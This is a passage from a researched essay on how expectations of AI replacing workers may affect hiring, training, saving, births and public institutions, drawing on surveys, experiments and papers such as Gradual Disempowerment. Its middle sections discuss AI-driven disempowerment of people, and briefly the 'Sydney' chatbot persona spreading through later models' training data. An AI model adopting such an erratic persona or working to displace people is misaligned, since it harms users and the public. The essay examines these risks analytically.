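Employers' expectations can come true in these ways only if employers act on them, and some say they already do. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that companies are cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do soon. According to Tom's Hardware, over 600 of about 1,000 executives in its survey said they had made such layoffs. Yet Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of chief executives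 of large American companies planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected it to increase their hiring. Both surveys could be accurate, since the first asked about past layoffs worldwide and the second about plans in the United States.

Laying off workers because AI is forecast to do their jobs doesn't make the forecast come true. The company has only acted early if AI can soon do the work, and it may have to rehire if AI can't. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) argues that such layoffs can defeat their own purpose, because they turn the remaining staff against AI, and staff attitudes strongly predict how much a firm gains from using it.

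The best test of how employers respond is an experiment with German tax advisers. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, asked them how much of the work in their field could be done by computers, then showed a randomly selected group the official estimates of 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. Those who saw the estimates raised their own, but did not change their hiring plans or the number of vacancies they advertised. They did plan more training for their staff.

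This is good evidence that believing a job can be automated doesn't necessarily lead an employer to stop hiring for it. However, German tax firms had been short of junior staff for years, which gave them a reason to keep hiring. The experiment also changed what employers believed about the technology, whereas in *The Reverse Big Push* employers have to form beliefs about one another.

### A test for self-fulfilment

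To test whether a prediction is self-fulfilling, one can ask whether it would be false if nobody believed it. Merton's bank passes, because it would have stayed open without the rumour. The models give different answers:

| Model | Prediction | If nobody believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | Training won't pay | False if training can pay 80, still true if it can pay only 25 |
| Banerjee and Wang | Firms will automate | Can be false in the middle region, still true above it |
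| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms will automate too much | Still true |
| Coate and Loury | Few people in this group are qualified | False, because more of them would train |
| Dalton and colleagues | I can't do much better than this | Can be false at middling wealth, still true for the poorest |

A vicious circle can occur without a self-fulfilling expectation. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a firm that automates because its staff have low skills. Automation leaves them with jobs that teach them little, so their skills stay low. The firm is stuck because its staff started with low skills, whether or not anyone predicted it. Pessimism is also unnecessary in Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), which shows that automating entry-level work can slow growth by moving beginners away from the best experts, even if there are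 as many entry-level jobs as before.

In the chain from redundancy to decline, perceived redundancy is the belief that the economy no longer needs people. This belief can help make people economically redundant only while training could still keep them employable. It causes withdrawal if people who would otherwise have studied or saved stop doing so. The models assume this response, and only evidence on actual schooling and saving can show whether it happens. The belief can confirm itself where both a good and a bad outcome are possible and enough people act on the expectation of the bad one. *The Reverse Big Push* suggests that such conditions exist but may be narrow.

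These models cover firms and skills, and none of them includes despair. The students in the training example don't enrol because they don't expect training to pay, and they would enrol if they expected 60% of their group to do the same. The people in the aspirations model come closest to giving up, but even they reach the goals they set. Someone who felt useless might not enrol even when training paid, which would make a bad outcome harder to escape than the models imply. The models also leave out parenthood and public life, so they support the redundancy loop much more than the lost-future loop.

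## Whether people already study, save and have children differently

If believing that the economy no longer needs them leads people to stop building a future, those who believe it should study less, save less and have fewer children than they otherwise would. Surveys can ask people what they plan to do, but people can easily say they will retrain and then not do it. Data on enrolments, savings and births are better evidence, though they rarely include what the people believed.

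### Fear and the intention to retrain

In *Human capital investment and perceived automation risks*, Innocenti and Golin (2022) found that workers in 16 countries who were more afraid of losing their job to a machine or an algorithm were more likely to intend to train outside work. About 18,000 workers took part, and 30% had this fear, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (2022). The link was stronger among people with an internal locus of control, who think that what happens to them depends mainly on what they do, as theories of helplessness would predict.

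These people may want to train for reasons other than fear. Ambitious workers, for example, might both worry more about technology and like courses more. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) tested whether fear itself was the cause. In spring 2022, they asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one how likely automation was to leave them without a job within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half the participants then received no information. The other half saw their own answer next to the average from an earlier survey of people in their occupation, so someone who had answered 20% might learn that others had said 45% on average.

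Among those who received no information, the more fearful were again much keener to retrain or change occupation. But seeing a figure higher than their own guess did not make people more likely to plan to do either. It made them favour higher taxes and a larger basic income, and made them more likely to say they would join a union. Those whose figure was 50 to 100 points above their guess wanted an average income tax rate four points higher. So fear may not be what makes fearful people keener to retrain.

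Joining a union is a way of taking part in public life, but the bad news also made people less inclined to vote in the next presidential election, a small sign of civic withdrawal. Seeing one number on a screen, some months before ChatGPT appeared, may have been too little to change anyone's career plans.

The evidence on actual training is less encouraging than the evidence on intended training. *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?* (Jansen, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the employees most at risk of automation take part in the least work-related learning. This doesn't show that they have given up, because they may not know their jobs are at risk, or they may have fewer opportunities to train.

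### Training for something else

The clearest evidence that expectations about AI have changed what young people do comes from Switzerland. Most Swiss teenagers start an apprenticeship of three or four years after compulsory school, and they can search for places on a national website. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) analysed the site's records from January 2021 to June 2023. After ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, searches fell by about 8%, after adjusting for the time of year, holidays and the popularity of each occupation. They fell by about 14% for mainly cognitive occupations and 5% for manual ones, and they fell most for occupations that demand the most language skill.

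Searches for apprenticeships had not begun to fall in the weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and employers did not offer significantly fewer places after it. ChatGPT is unlikely to have put many people out of work within weeks, so the likely cause is a change in what teenagers expected. They do not seem to have simply switched from office work to manual trades, because searches for the trades fell too. It is unclear what they did instead, though some may have stayed at school and others may have searched less but still found a place. Searches are still some guide to later enrolment, since Goller and Wolter found in earlier work that when an occupation attracted more searches, more people signed apprenticeship contracts in it the following year.

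American students seem mostly to have switched subjects rather than given up on college. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) reports preliminary figures for autumn 2026. Computer science at four-year colleges had 12.4% fewer undergraduates than a year earlier, while engineering and health each grew by more than 6%. The total number of undergraduates rose by 0.6%. Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that computing lost 18.4% of its undergraduates and 27.1% of its graduate students over two years.

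Some students are moving towards AI and related subjects. Nearly 80,000 were taking degrees in data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. The Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026) describes a psychology student with no coding background who added a minor in AI to stand out to employers. Northwestern University's computer science department has fewer new students of its own but is trying to hire three more professors, partly to teach students from other departments.

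The overall enrolment figure for 2026 may be too high. The early estimate of undergraduate growth for autumn 2025 was 2.4%, but the final figure in the National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026) was 1.2%. A downward revision of the same size would turn the 2026 rise into a small fall. Rising enrolment also doesn't prove confidence, because people return to college when job prospects feel shaky, as Jeff Strohl of Georgetown University points out in KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026).

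Students are also choosing shorter courses. Enrolment in short, job-related programmes at community colleges grew by 28% in the year to autumn 2025, and the number of master's students fell by 3.7% a year later. Cost probably explains part of this, and visa restrictions have kept some foreign students away from master's courses. But people who cannot tell which skills will be worth having in five years also have good reason to choose a course that will benefit them within a year. They might plan less far ahead while remaining enrolled, and enrolment figures would not show the change.

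Students say AI is one reason for the changes of subject. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which promotes access to college, surveyed about 3,800 undergraduates in autumn 2025, according to Good Times' *AI and Career Choices*. Zhang and Johnson's *AI has students rethinking their majors* reports that 16% of these students said AI had already led them to change their programme. Computing students were reacting partly to actual unemployment, since 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, about three points more than the overall rate.

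Students who remain in computing are anxious but still studying. For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students scored 4.82 for having learned, or wanting to learn, more skills in their field because of AI, and 3.21 for having considered leaving a field or having left one. However, the researchers used flyers and word of mouth to recruit people still enrolled in computing, so the sample excluded anyone who had dropped out.

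All this looks much more like people retraining than giving up. Switching subjects can still harm the field people leave if too few others train for it, as in the earlier example of a year group.

### Why people might save less, or more

People who expect AI to transform the economy may save less or more, depending on where they think their own income will come from. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two periods, now and later, and no interest. Someone earns $40,000 now and wants to spend equally in both periods.

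- They expect to earn $40,000 later: they save nothing.
- They expect AI to make them rich, with $100,000 later: they borrow $30,000 now and spend $70,000 in each period.
- They expect machines to take their wage and leave them with no income: they save $20,000 and spend $20,000 in each period.

All three are planning for their future. A person who has withdrawn expects no income later and spends the whole $40,000 anyway. Low saving is therefore a sign of withdrawal only in people who think they will need the money.

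*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) focuses on two cases in which people save less. In one, AI raises economic growth above 30% a year, so people will be far richer later and have little reason to save now. In the other, AI causes human extinction, so nobody will be left to spend the savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders, so real (after-inflation) interest rates rise.

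Interest rates cannot show whether people expect rapid growth or fear extinction, because both raise rates. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is r = ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and extinction risk is zero, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise the rate to 11%, and so would an extinction risk of 8% a year with growth still at 2%.

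In a post making the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. AI progress since then has made the second possibility easier to believe.

### What interest rates leave out

Interest rates can rise even when people save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect the wealthy to control more of the future AI labour. Each household saves hard to secure a larger share, but since they all do so, nobody's share grows. One-year interest rates in the model reach 9.85% or 16.34%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival it uses, compared with about 3% if wealth brings no such advantage. The predicted saving is so extreme that real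 people would probably save less.

A later model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives the opposite result for interest rates. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. If this is possible, low rates do not show that investors doubt AI will transform the economy.

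*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that yields on American government bonds, the interest that investors earn on them, fell around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. The average fall was more than 0.12 percentage points, and yields were still lower 15 trading days after the release. Simple theory predicts that yields would have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction and limitless wealth less likely, or both.

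They reach these conclusions by treating the whole economy as a single typical consumer. This leaves out people who expect the economy to boom while their own wages disappear, and who buy bonds to prepare. Their purchases would also push yields down, and theirs is the belief that matters for the redundancy scenario. But bond prices also depend on large investors, so they are a poor substitute for figures on household saving. Golin and Rauh mention saving as a third way for workers to respond to the fear of automation, but they studied only the other two, politics and work. Their experiment could easily be extended to saving by asking participants for permission to look at their bank records.

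### Births where men lost their jobs

Research on births has mostly studied people who actually lost work. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson examined parts of the United States where foreign competition destroyed factory jobs. Where men's earnings fell relative to women's, fewer people married and fewer had children. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, reviews this and similar research and reports that these declines were largest among less educated men. A rise in teenage births sometimes offset part of the decline, but teenage births are now so much rarer that this is less likely to happen again.

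Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied American regions where industrial robots spread. Adserà explains that the robots damaged men's job prospects, which made the men less attractive as husbands, and more births took place outside marriage. But the overall birth rate did not change, because births within marriage fell by a similar amount.

We can't tell from either study whether the men thought they were unneeded. A man who has lost a factory wage may be unable to afford a family home, whatever he thinks of his own worth. The robot study is slight evidence against the redundancy scenario, since people in the affected regions kept having about as many children as before, though in less secure circumstances.

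### Imagined futures

The Italian demographer Daniele Vignoli and colleagues argue that people's current jobs and incomes don't fully explain whether they plan to have children. Parenthood commits people for decades, and nobody can calculate what those decades will bring. Couples therefore rely on how they imagine the future, which depends partly on stories from family, friends and the media. A woman on a temporary contract who can picture things working out may be more willing to have a child than a man with a secure job who can't.

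Vignoli and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with people in couples in Italy and Norway. They randomly gave each participant an optimistic or a pessimistic account of future economic conditions, then asked about plans to have children. The accounts changed what people said they intended, and random assignment means that differences in participants' own incomes cannot explain this. However, people may change their plans over the next few years because of rent, work or discussions with their partner.

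Chiara Comolli and Vignoli studied actual births in Italy around the debt crisis of 2011. The gap between Italian and German bond yields was constantly in the news, and many Italians searched for it online. Comolli and Vignoli estimate that the resulting sense of uncertainty lowered the birth rate by a few per cent. But the crisis also brought spending cuts and unemployment, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of hardship.

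This research was about economic prospects in general, not whether people expected to be needed. But its findings make it plausible that a bleak forecast about AI could reduce births before AI reduced anyone's income, though a forecast of plenty might increase them.

### Whether AI will lower birth rates

Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI will probably lower them. He expects it to reduce the earnings and status of young people, perhaps especially men, and to offer them companions that are easier to live with than a partner. He compares AI with contraception, television and smartphones, which he thinks also lowered birth rates. He acknowledges that this is speculation. His argument is mostly about money and distraction, and hardly depends on whether people feel unneeded.

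The long decline in births is the main reason to doubt that AI explains current birth rates. American women had about 3.6 children each at the 1960 peak of the baby boom and a record low of 1.62 in 2023 (Yango 2026, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*). Roughly two-thirds of the babies born in 2023 were conceived before ChatGPT existed. In China, births began to fall steeply after 2017 (Sumner, *Fertility and the AI event horizon*).

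Housing is another possible cause. The United Nations' 2026 *World Cities Report* puts the average price of a home worldwide at 11.2 years of a typical household's income, up from 9.3 years in 2010. These figures don't show how many couples put off having children because of the cost.

A third explanation is that single life has become more fun. Yanagimoto (2026), in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, studies Japan, where few people have children outside marriage. Among single people aged 25 to 34, about a quarter said they stayed single partly to enjoy their hobbies. A first child reduced women's leisure by about 34 hours a week and men's by about seven. As video games and social media improve, losing those hours means giving up more enjoyment.

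In Yanagimoto's model, better leisure technology, together with women's rising wages and changing roles at home, accounts for 73.1% of the fall in fertility between 2005–2009 and 2019–2023, but only 21.1% of the fall in marriage. Leisure technology contributed most to the fall in fertility. These are model results, however, and the share of single people who give each of the main reasons for not marrying has changed little since 1992. If better games were keeping people single, one might expect more of them to mention hobbies now.

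If the leisure explanation is right, the pattern looks more like comfortable obsolescence than despair. AI could strengthen it by providing better entertainment, even if no one came to believe they were useless.

AI might also raise birth rates. In Yango's model it does so slightly, because it makes workers more productive and raises their wages, which makes children easier to afford. The effect reverses only if machines can replace workers far more easily than most current estimates suggest. Yango considers this implausible, but it is close to what the redundancy scenario assumes. Adserà describes how AI could also help parents by taking over some housework and care. In one survey, AI researchers estimated that machines could take over 44% of the time people spend on housework within a decade, but only 28% of the time they spend on care. Sumner thinks that if robots did nearly all the work,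 people might have even fewer children because they had so many toys, or might make large families the centre of their lives.

### Belief or lost income

To show that belief matters, researchers need people whose expectations changed while their income did not. Among the studies that recorded what people did, the Swiss apprenticeship study comes closest. Teenagers searched less almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before many people could have lost their jobs to it. The two randomised experiments also isolated the effect of belief, but they measured only attitudes and intentions. Bad news about automation changed American workers' politics but not their plans to retrain, while a story about the economy changed Italian and Norwegian couples' plans for children.

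The research on factories and robots shows what happens to marriage and births when men lose work and income, but it does not separately estimate the effect of their beliefs. American computing students and Italian couples in 2011 had both forecasts and real trouble around them to react to, so their behaviour could reflect either. The research on interest rates does not establish how beliefs affect household saving.

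The three studies that isolate belief deal with beliefs about technology, jobs or the economy. The lost-future loop also depends on the belief that people whom the economy doesn't need have no future worth preparing for. An experiment could test this by promising every participant the same comfortable income, telling only some of them that nobody would need their work, and seeing whether those people were less willing than the others to study or have children.

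## Why institutions may stop investing in people

Someone who wants to study, start a business or raise children relies on schools, courts and clinics that other people pay for. Governments and employers pay partly out of decency and partly because healthy, educated people produce more. If machines did most of the work, governments and employers would have less economic reason to pay, and even people who still wanted to build a future could lose the help they need.

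Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, and the child later pays $150,000 more in tax as a result. The government gains $50,000. If competition from machines cuts the extra tax to $10,000, the government loses $90,000. It may still pay for the education, because voters want schools or ministers believe in them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

### What the economy, the state and culture need people for

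Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that large social systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, which limits how badly anyone in charge can treat the public. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI could remove it even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

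Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If people lose their wages, firms will sell to whoever has money. People might still be richer than they are today while influencing a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

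Part of this argument, "anticipatory disinvestment", closely resembles the redundancy loop. Firms and workers who expect machines to take over a task stop developing people's ability to do it and put the money into AI, which brings the takeover closer. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has predicted that companies will freeze hiring while they wait for next year's better AI workers, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*. The German tax firms described earlier did not do this when they learned how much of their work computers could do.

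Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights, and that it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces and plenty of tax from AI companies would need far less from the public, and its surveillance might detect protests before they grew.

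The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas and habits have needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, ideas could keep spreading however much they harmed their followers.

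An early and fairly harmless case of AI models passing on behavior through training data is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some of those models adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The belief that people aren't worth the cost of supporting might ordinarily fade, because those who act on it have fewer children to teach it to, but AI models could keep spreading it in the same way.

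### How each weakens the others

These systems could correct one another if, for instance, voters taxed AI companies or public opinion shamed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also use their money to influence laws and public attitudes. The tobacco industry did so for decades, and AI companies already have reason to lobby against rules that would cut their profits.

Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. But people would then depend on a payment the state could cut, while the state would rely less on their taxes. Similarly, a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read.

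In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that paying tax matters so much. He alludes to the 47% of Americans whom the presidential candidate Mitt Romney dismissed as paying no income tax, but who could still vote. In his view, people have leverage because they can strike, rebel or not turn up for work. This seems the better account, but the outlook is no better, because people gain nothing by striking if nobody needs their work.

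### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil revenue can do without the money its people bring in. It needs enough workers to get the oil to port, but gains little by educating everyone else. This is one explanation of the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

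Drago and Laine expect AI to create stronger versions of the same incentives, because it won't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs. They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but say that nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. The average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil.

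But oil states differ greatly. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

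Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they have reason to fear a revolt. If they are right, a government that doesn't need people's work may still provide clinics and schools, as long as it has to worry that they might rebel. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the government could spot a conspiracy early and defeat an uprising with drones.

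Another historical example offered for this argument is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell once armies needed them. The example fits the argument, but a link between metals and inequality in ancient societies is weak evidence for what a modern democracy would do.

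### The end of ambition

Laine also argues that talent is currently surprisingly hard to buy, which helps people who start with nothing. Talent is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and gifted people often care more about their own project than about a salary. So a rich investor has to back an unknown founder with a good idea, and the founder may end up rich too.

If AI could replace workers, institutions would no longer need to search for talented people, because anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best researcher as they liked. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. *The Intelligence Curse* also considers other ways outsiders rise. Science may close to them first, since machines learn fastest where answers are easy to check. Thinkers like Keynes had influence partly because genius was rare, and AI would make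 it common. Politics may stay open longest, because most voters will probably want human politicians.

Even in the best case Laine describes, society resembles Norway but is richer, more static and more unequal. Everyone lives well, but people without capital can't affect anything beyond their own social circle, and a family's standing depends on what its members did before AGI, such as whether an uncle worked at OpenAI.

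This would take away one kind of future, but perhaps not the one most people plan for. Few people ever found a large company or change how others think, and those who don't still raise children and save for a house. The loss might do more harm if people care about having the chance to rise even when they never try. Laine also notes that AI currently makes it easier to start a business, because a small team can do more without hiring.

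### When keeping people looks wasteful

Duvenaud describes how governments that have lost a reason to help people might also gain a reason to take things from them. He told 80,000 Hours that most people would probably do well at first, because nearly all goods and services would become cheaper. The trouble would come later, once the machine economy had doubled many times and a basic resource such as land or energy had become scarce again.

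The land and energy used by a family living contentedly on an acre could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings, which many people or machines might consider more deserving. Keeping the family there could then seem "criminally decadent". Duvenaud points out that people already make a mild version of this argument when they defend property taxes on the grounds that the taxes push older people out of houses that are too big for them.

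Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the rest of space, so machines could easily leave it to people. Duvenaud answered that people would need somebody to make that deal with. He compared the situation to a forest where monkeys live beside a growing city. A unified government might protect the forest for them, but without one, whoever lives next to it has good reason to take the last of it. He conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the wealth.

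This is by far the most speculative claim in the section, and it concerns a distant future. It matters here because people may come to believe the same thing about themselves. Someone who thinks "I cost more than I am worth" would be in a weak position to object if a planning office reached the same conclusion.

### From feeling unneeded to being neglected

Governments could cut spending on people who were perfectly confident and active, so the institutional argument doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. But if rulers share wealth with people they fear, as in Oman, people who have given up are easier to neglect. The two halves would join as follows:

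- Belief: people think AI will replace workers. Surveys have observed this.
- Disengagement: they trust democracy less and want less part in politics. Experiments have observed this in attitudes.
- Lost leverage: they vote less and settle for worse terms at work. This is argued.
- Neglect: governments and firms invest less in them. This is argued for AI, with some oil states as a partial precedent.
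- Confirmation: worse schools and services seem to prove that nobody needs them. This is argued.

The best evidence on disengagement comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). In survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who expected AI to replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy than those who expected it to create them. In an experiment with about 1,200 people in Britain, later repeated in the United States, participants who read that AI would replace human work lost more trust in democracy than those who read that it would create work, and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future.

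The study compared a gloomy message with a cheerful one, so the cheerful one may account for some of the difference. The study also did not examine the psychological mechanism, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Participants may have felt unneeded, or they may have blamed politicians for letting AI take jobs.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with different results. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a pessimistic or optimistic statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and others read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change willingness to sign a petition.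 The optimistic statement reduced that willingness by three points.

The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, which may be why the bad news didn't put people off. Neither study recorded whether anyone later voted or asked for a pay rise. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news made workers more willing to join a union but less inclined to vote, so people might bargain more while voting less.

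The last step, from neglect to feeling unneeded, is the hardest to test. IPPR links spending cuts to young Britons' loss of confidence, which fits the idea that neglect makes people feel unneeded. But a young person who loses a youth club may be gloomier for many other reasons.

### Pensioners, Norwegians and shareholders

Democracies already spend heavily on people who don't produce anything for sale. The argument about incentives can explain spending on pensioners fairly easily, because pensioners vote and most other voters expect to grow old. Disabled people who can't work are a smaller group with less political power, so spending on them is better evidence that moral commitments matter. Laine accepts that Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth also led states to care more about people, and AI would greatly increase that wealth.

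But working people currently pay for both groups, and no democracy has had to support an electorate in which hardly anyone worked. Pensions also cover living costs without preparing anyone for a future, so a government could treat all its citizens as generously as it treats pensioners and still close the universities.

Norway is a difficult case for Drago and Laine's argument that states invest less in their people when they don't rely on them for revenue. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, yet its people are among the richest and happiest in the world, and its public investment fund is worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable, honest officials when it found oil, and that few countries are like that.

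But the research they cite found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the loss of democracy that usually follows. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was a democracy long before it had AI, so Norway may be a better guide to its future than Equatorial Guinea. Even so, Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people to work, so its example can't show whether a democracy would keep educating people whose work it no longer needed.

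The remaining objection is that people will own the machines, and if the profits go to many human owners, people as a whole will be richer and harder to ignore. Duvenaud replies that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new ones. English aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the fortunes it created. He adds that ordinary savers had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI, which were still private companies when he spoke.

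Wide ownership may not stay wide, either. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel revive the economist Thomas Piketty's point that the rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can hire better money managers. Suppose one family has $10,000 invested at 4% a year and another has $10 million at 8%. After fifty years of reinvesting everything, the first has about $71,000 and the second about $469 million, so the gap has grown from 1,000 times to about 6,600 times. Today, wages let the first family catch up a little. Without wages, the family would need the government to redistribute wealth, which again raises the question of why a government would do so.

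### Resignation and protest in 2026

Some people marched about the future in 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if they had given up on it. Others signed letters and drafted laws. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

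On 17 September, dozens of people marched through San Francisco to demand a halt to the AI race (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). On 5 December, hundreds marched in London behind banners such as "It's not too late to regulate" (Anews, *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The organisers wanted ordinary people rather than technology companies to shape the rules, and opponents of new data centres joined them.

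The letter and the marches are poor evidence of how people who feel unneeded behave. The letter's signatories work for AI companies and include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so they have more influence over AI than almost anyone. Many of the marchers feared something other than redundancy. The protesters quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which covers a separate march by Pause AI UK, spoke of extinction and loss of control, which people can fear without doubting their own worth.

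The protests were also small. The San Francisco march took place beside a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city. People who want change don't often act, even when acting is easy. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, but only about 3% of the sample did when given a link at the end of the survey. Some of the others were probably tired of answering questions by then.

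Anger could slow withdrawal. People are usually angry at somebody who could have acted differently, so an angry person may still think the outcome could change. Enough angry people could prevent the mass redundancy that was forecast, making the forecast what Merton called a suicidal prophecy. Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to become something like full-time activists, since they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more. He thinks this would make politics so unstable that governments would have reason to take power away from these citizens.

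Anger could also turn into resignation. People who march for years and change nothing learn that marching is useless, much as the man in Marienthal learned that applying for jobs was useless after 130 applications went unanswered. Ioan Marc Jones, a spokesman for the London march, said that many people were scared and "don't know what to do about AI". People who feel that way could join a movement or stop reading the news.

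Gallup's figures show that young Americans are growing angrier, but they can't show whether anger protects against withdrawal or comes before it. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years. If anger protects against withdrawal, people who were angry in 2026 should continue to vote and study more than equally pessimistic people who were sad but not angry. If anger comes before withdrawal, this difference should last only until the angry people conclude that nobody is listening.

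## Communities that lost their place in the world

Marienthal lost its factory but kept its language, families and country. Other communities have lost a whole way of life, and people who worry about economic redundancy sometimes cite them as evidence of what it could do to everyone. They are good evidence only if losing a role caused the harm, but most of them lost land, health, income or self-rule at the same time.

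### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow, a people of the northern American plains, lived by hunting buffalo and fighting rivals for hunting grounds. By the mid-1880s the herds were gone and the US government had confined the Crow to a reservation. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would say almost nothing about the reservation years. He said that once the buffalo had gone, his people's hearts fell to the ground and nothing could raise them, and that "after this nothing happened."

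The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around those last words. He reads them as a literal statement more than as a description of depression, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in a review for The New York Review of Books. Crow honour centred on "counting coups", or tallying certain acts of daring, such as planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defending it to the death, or stealing a horse tied up in an enemy's camp. These acts made sense only while tribes fought one another. On the reservation, taking a neighbouring tribe's horse was just theft, and planting a coup-stick only re-enacted what warriors had once done.

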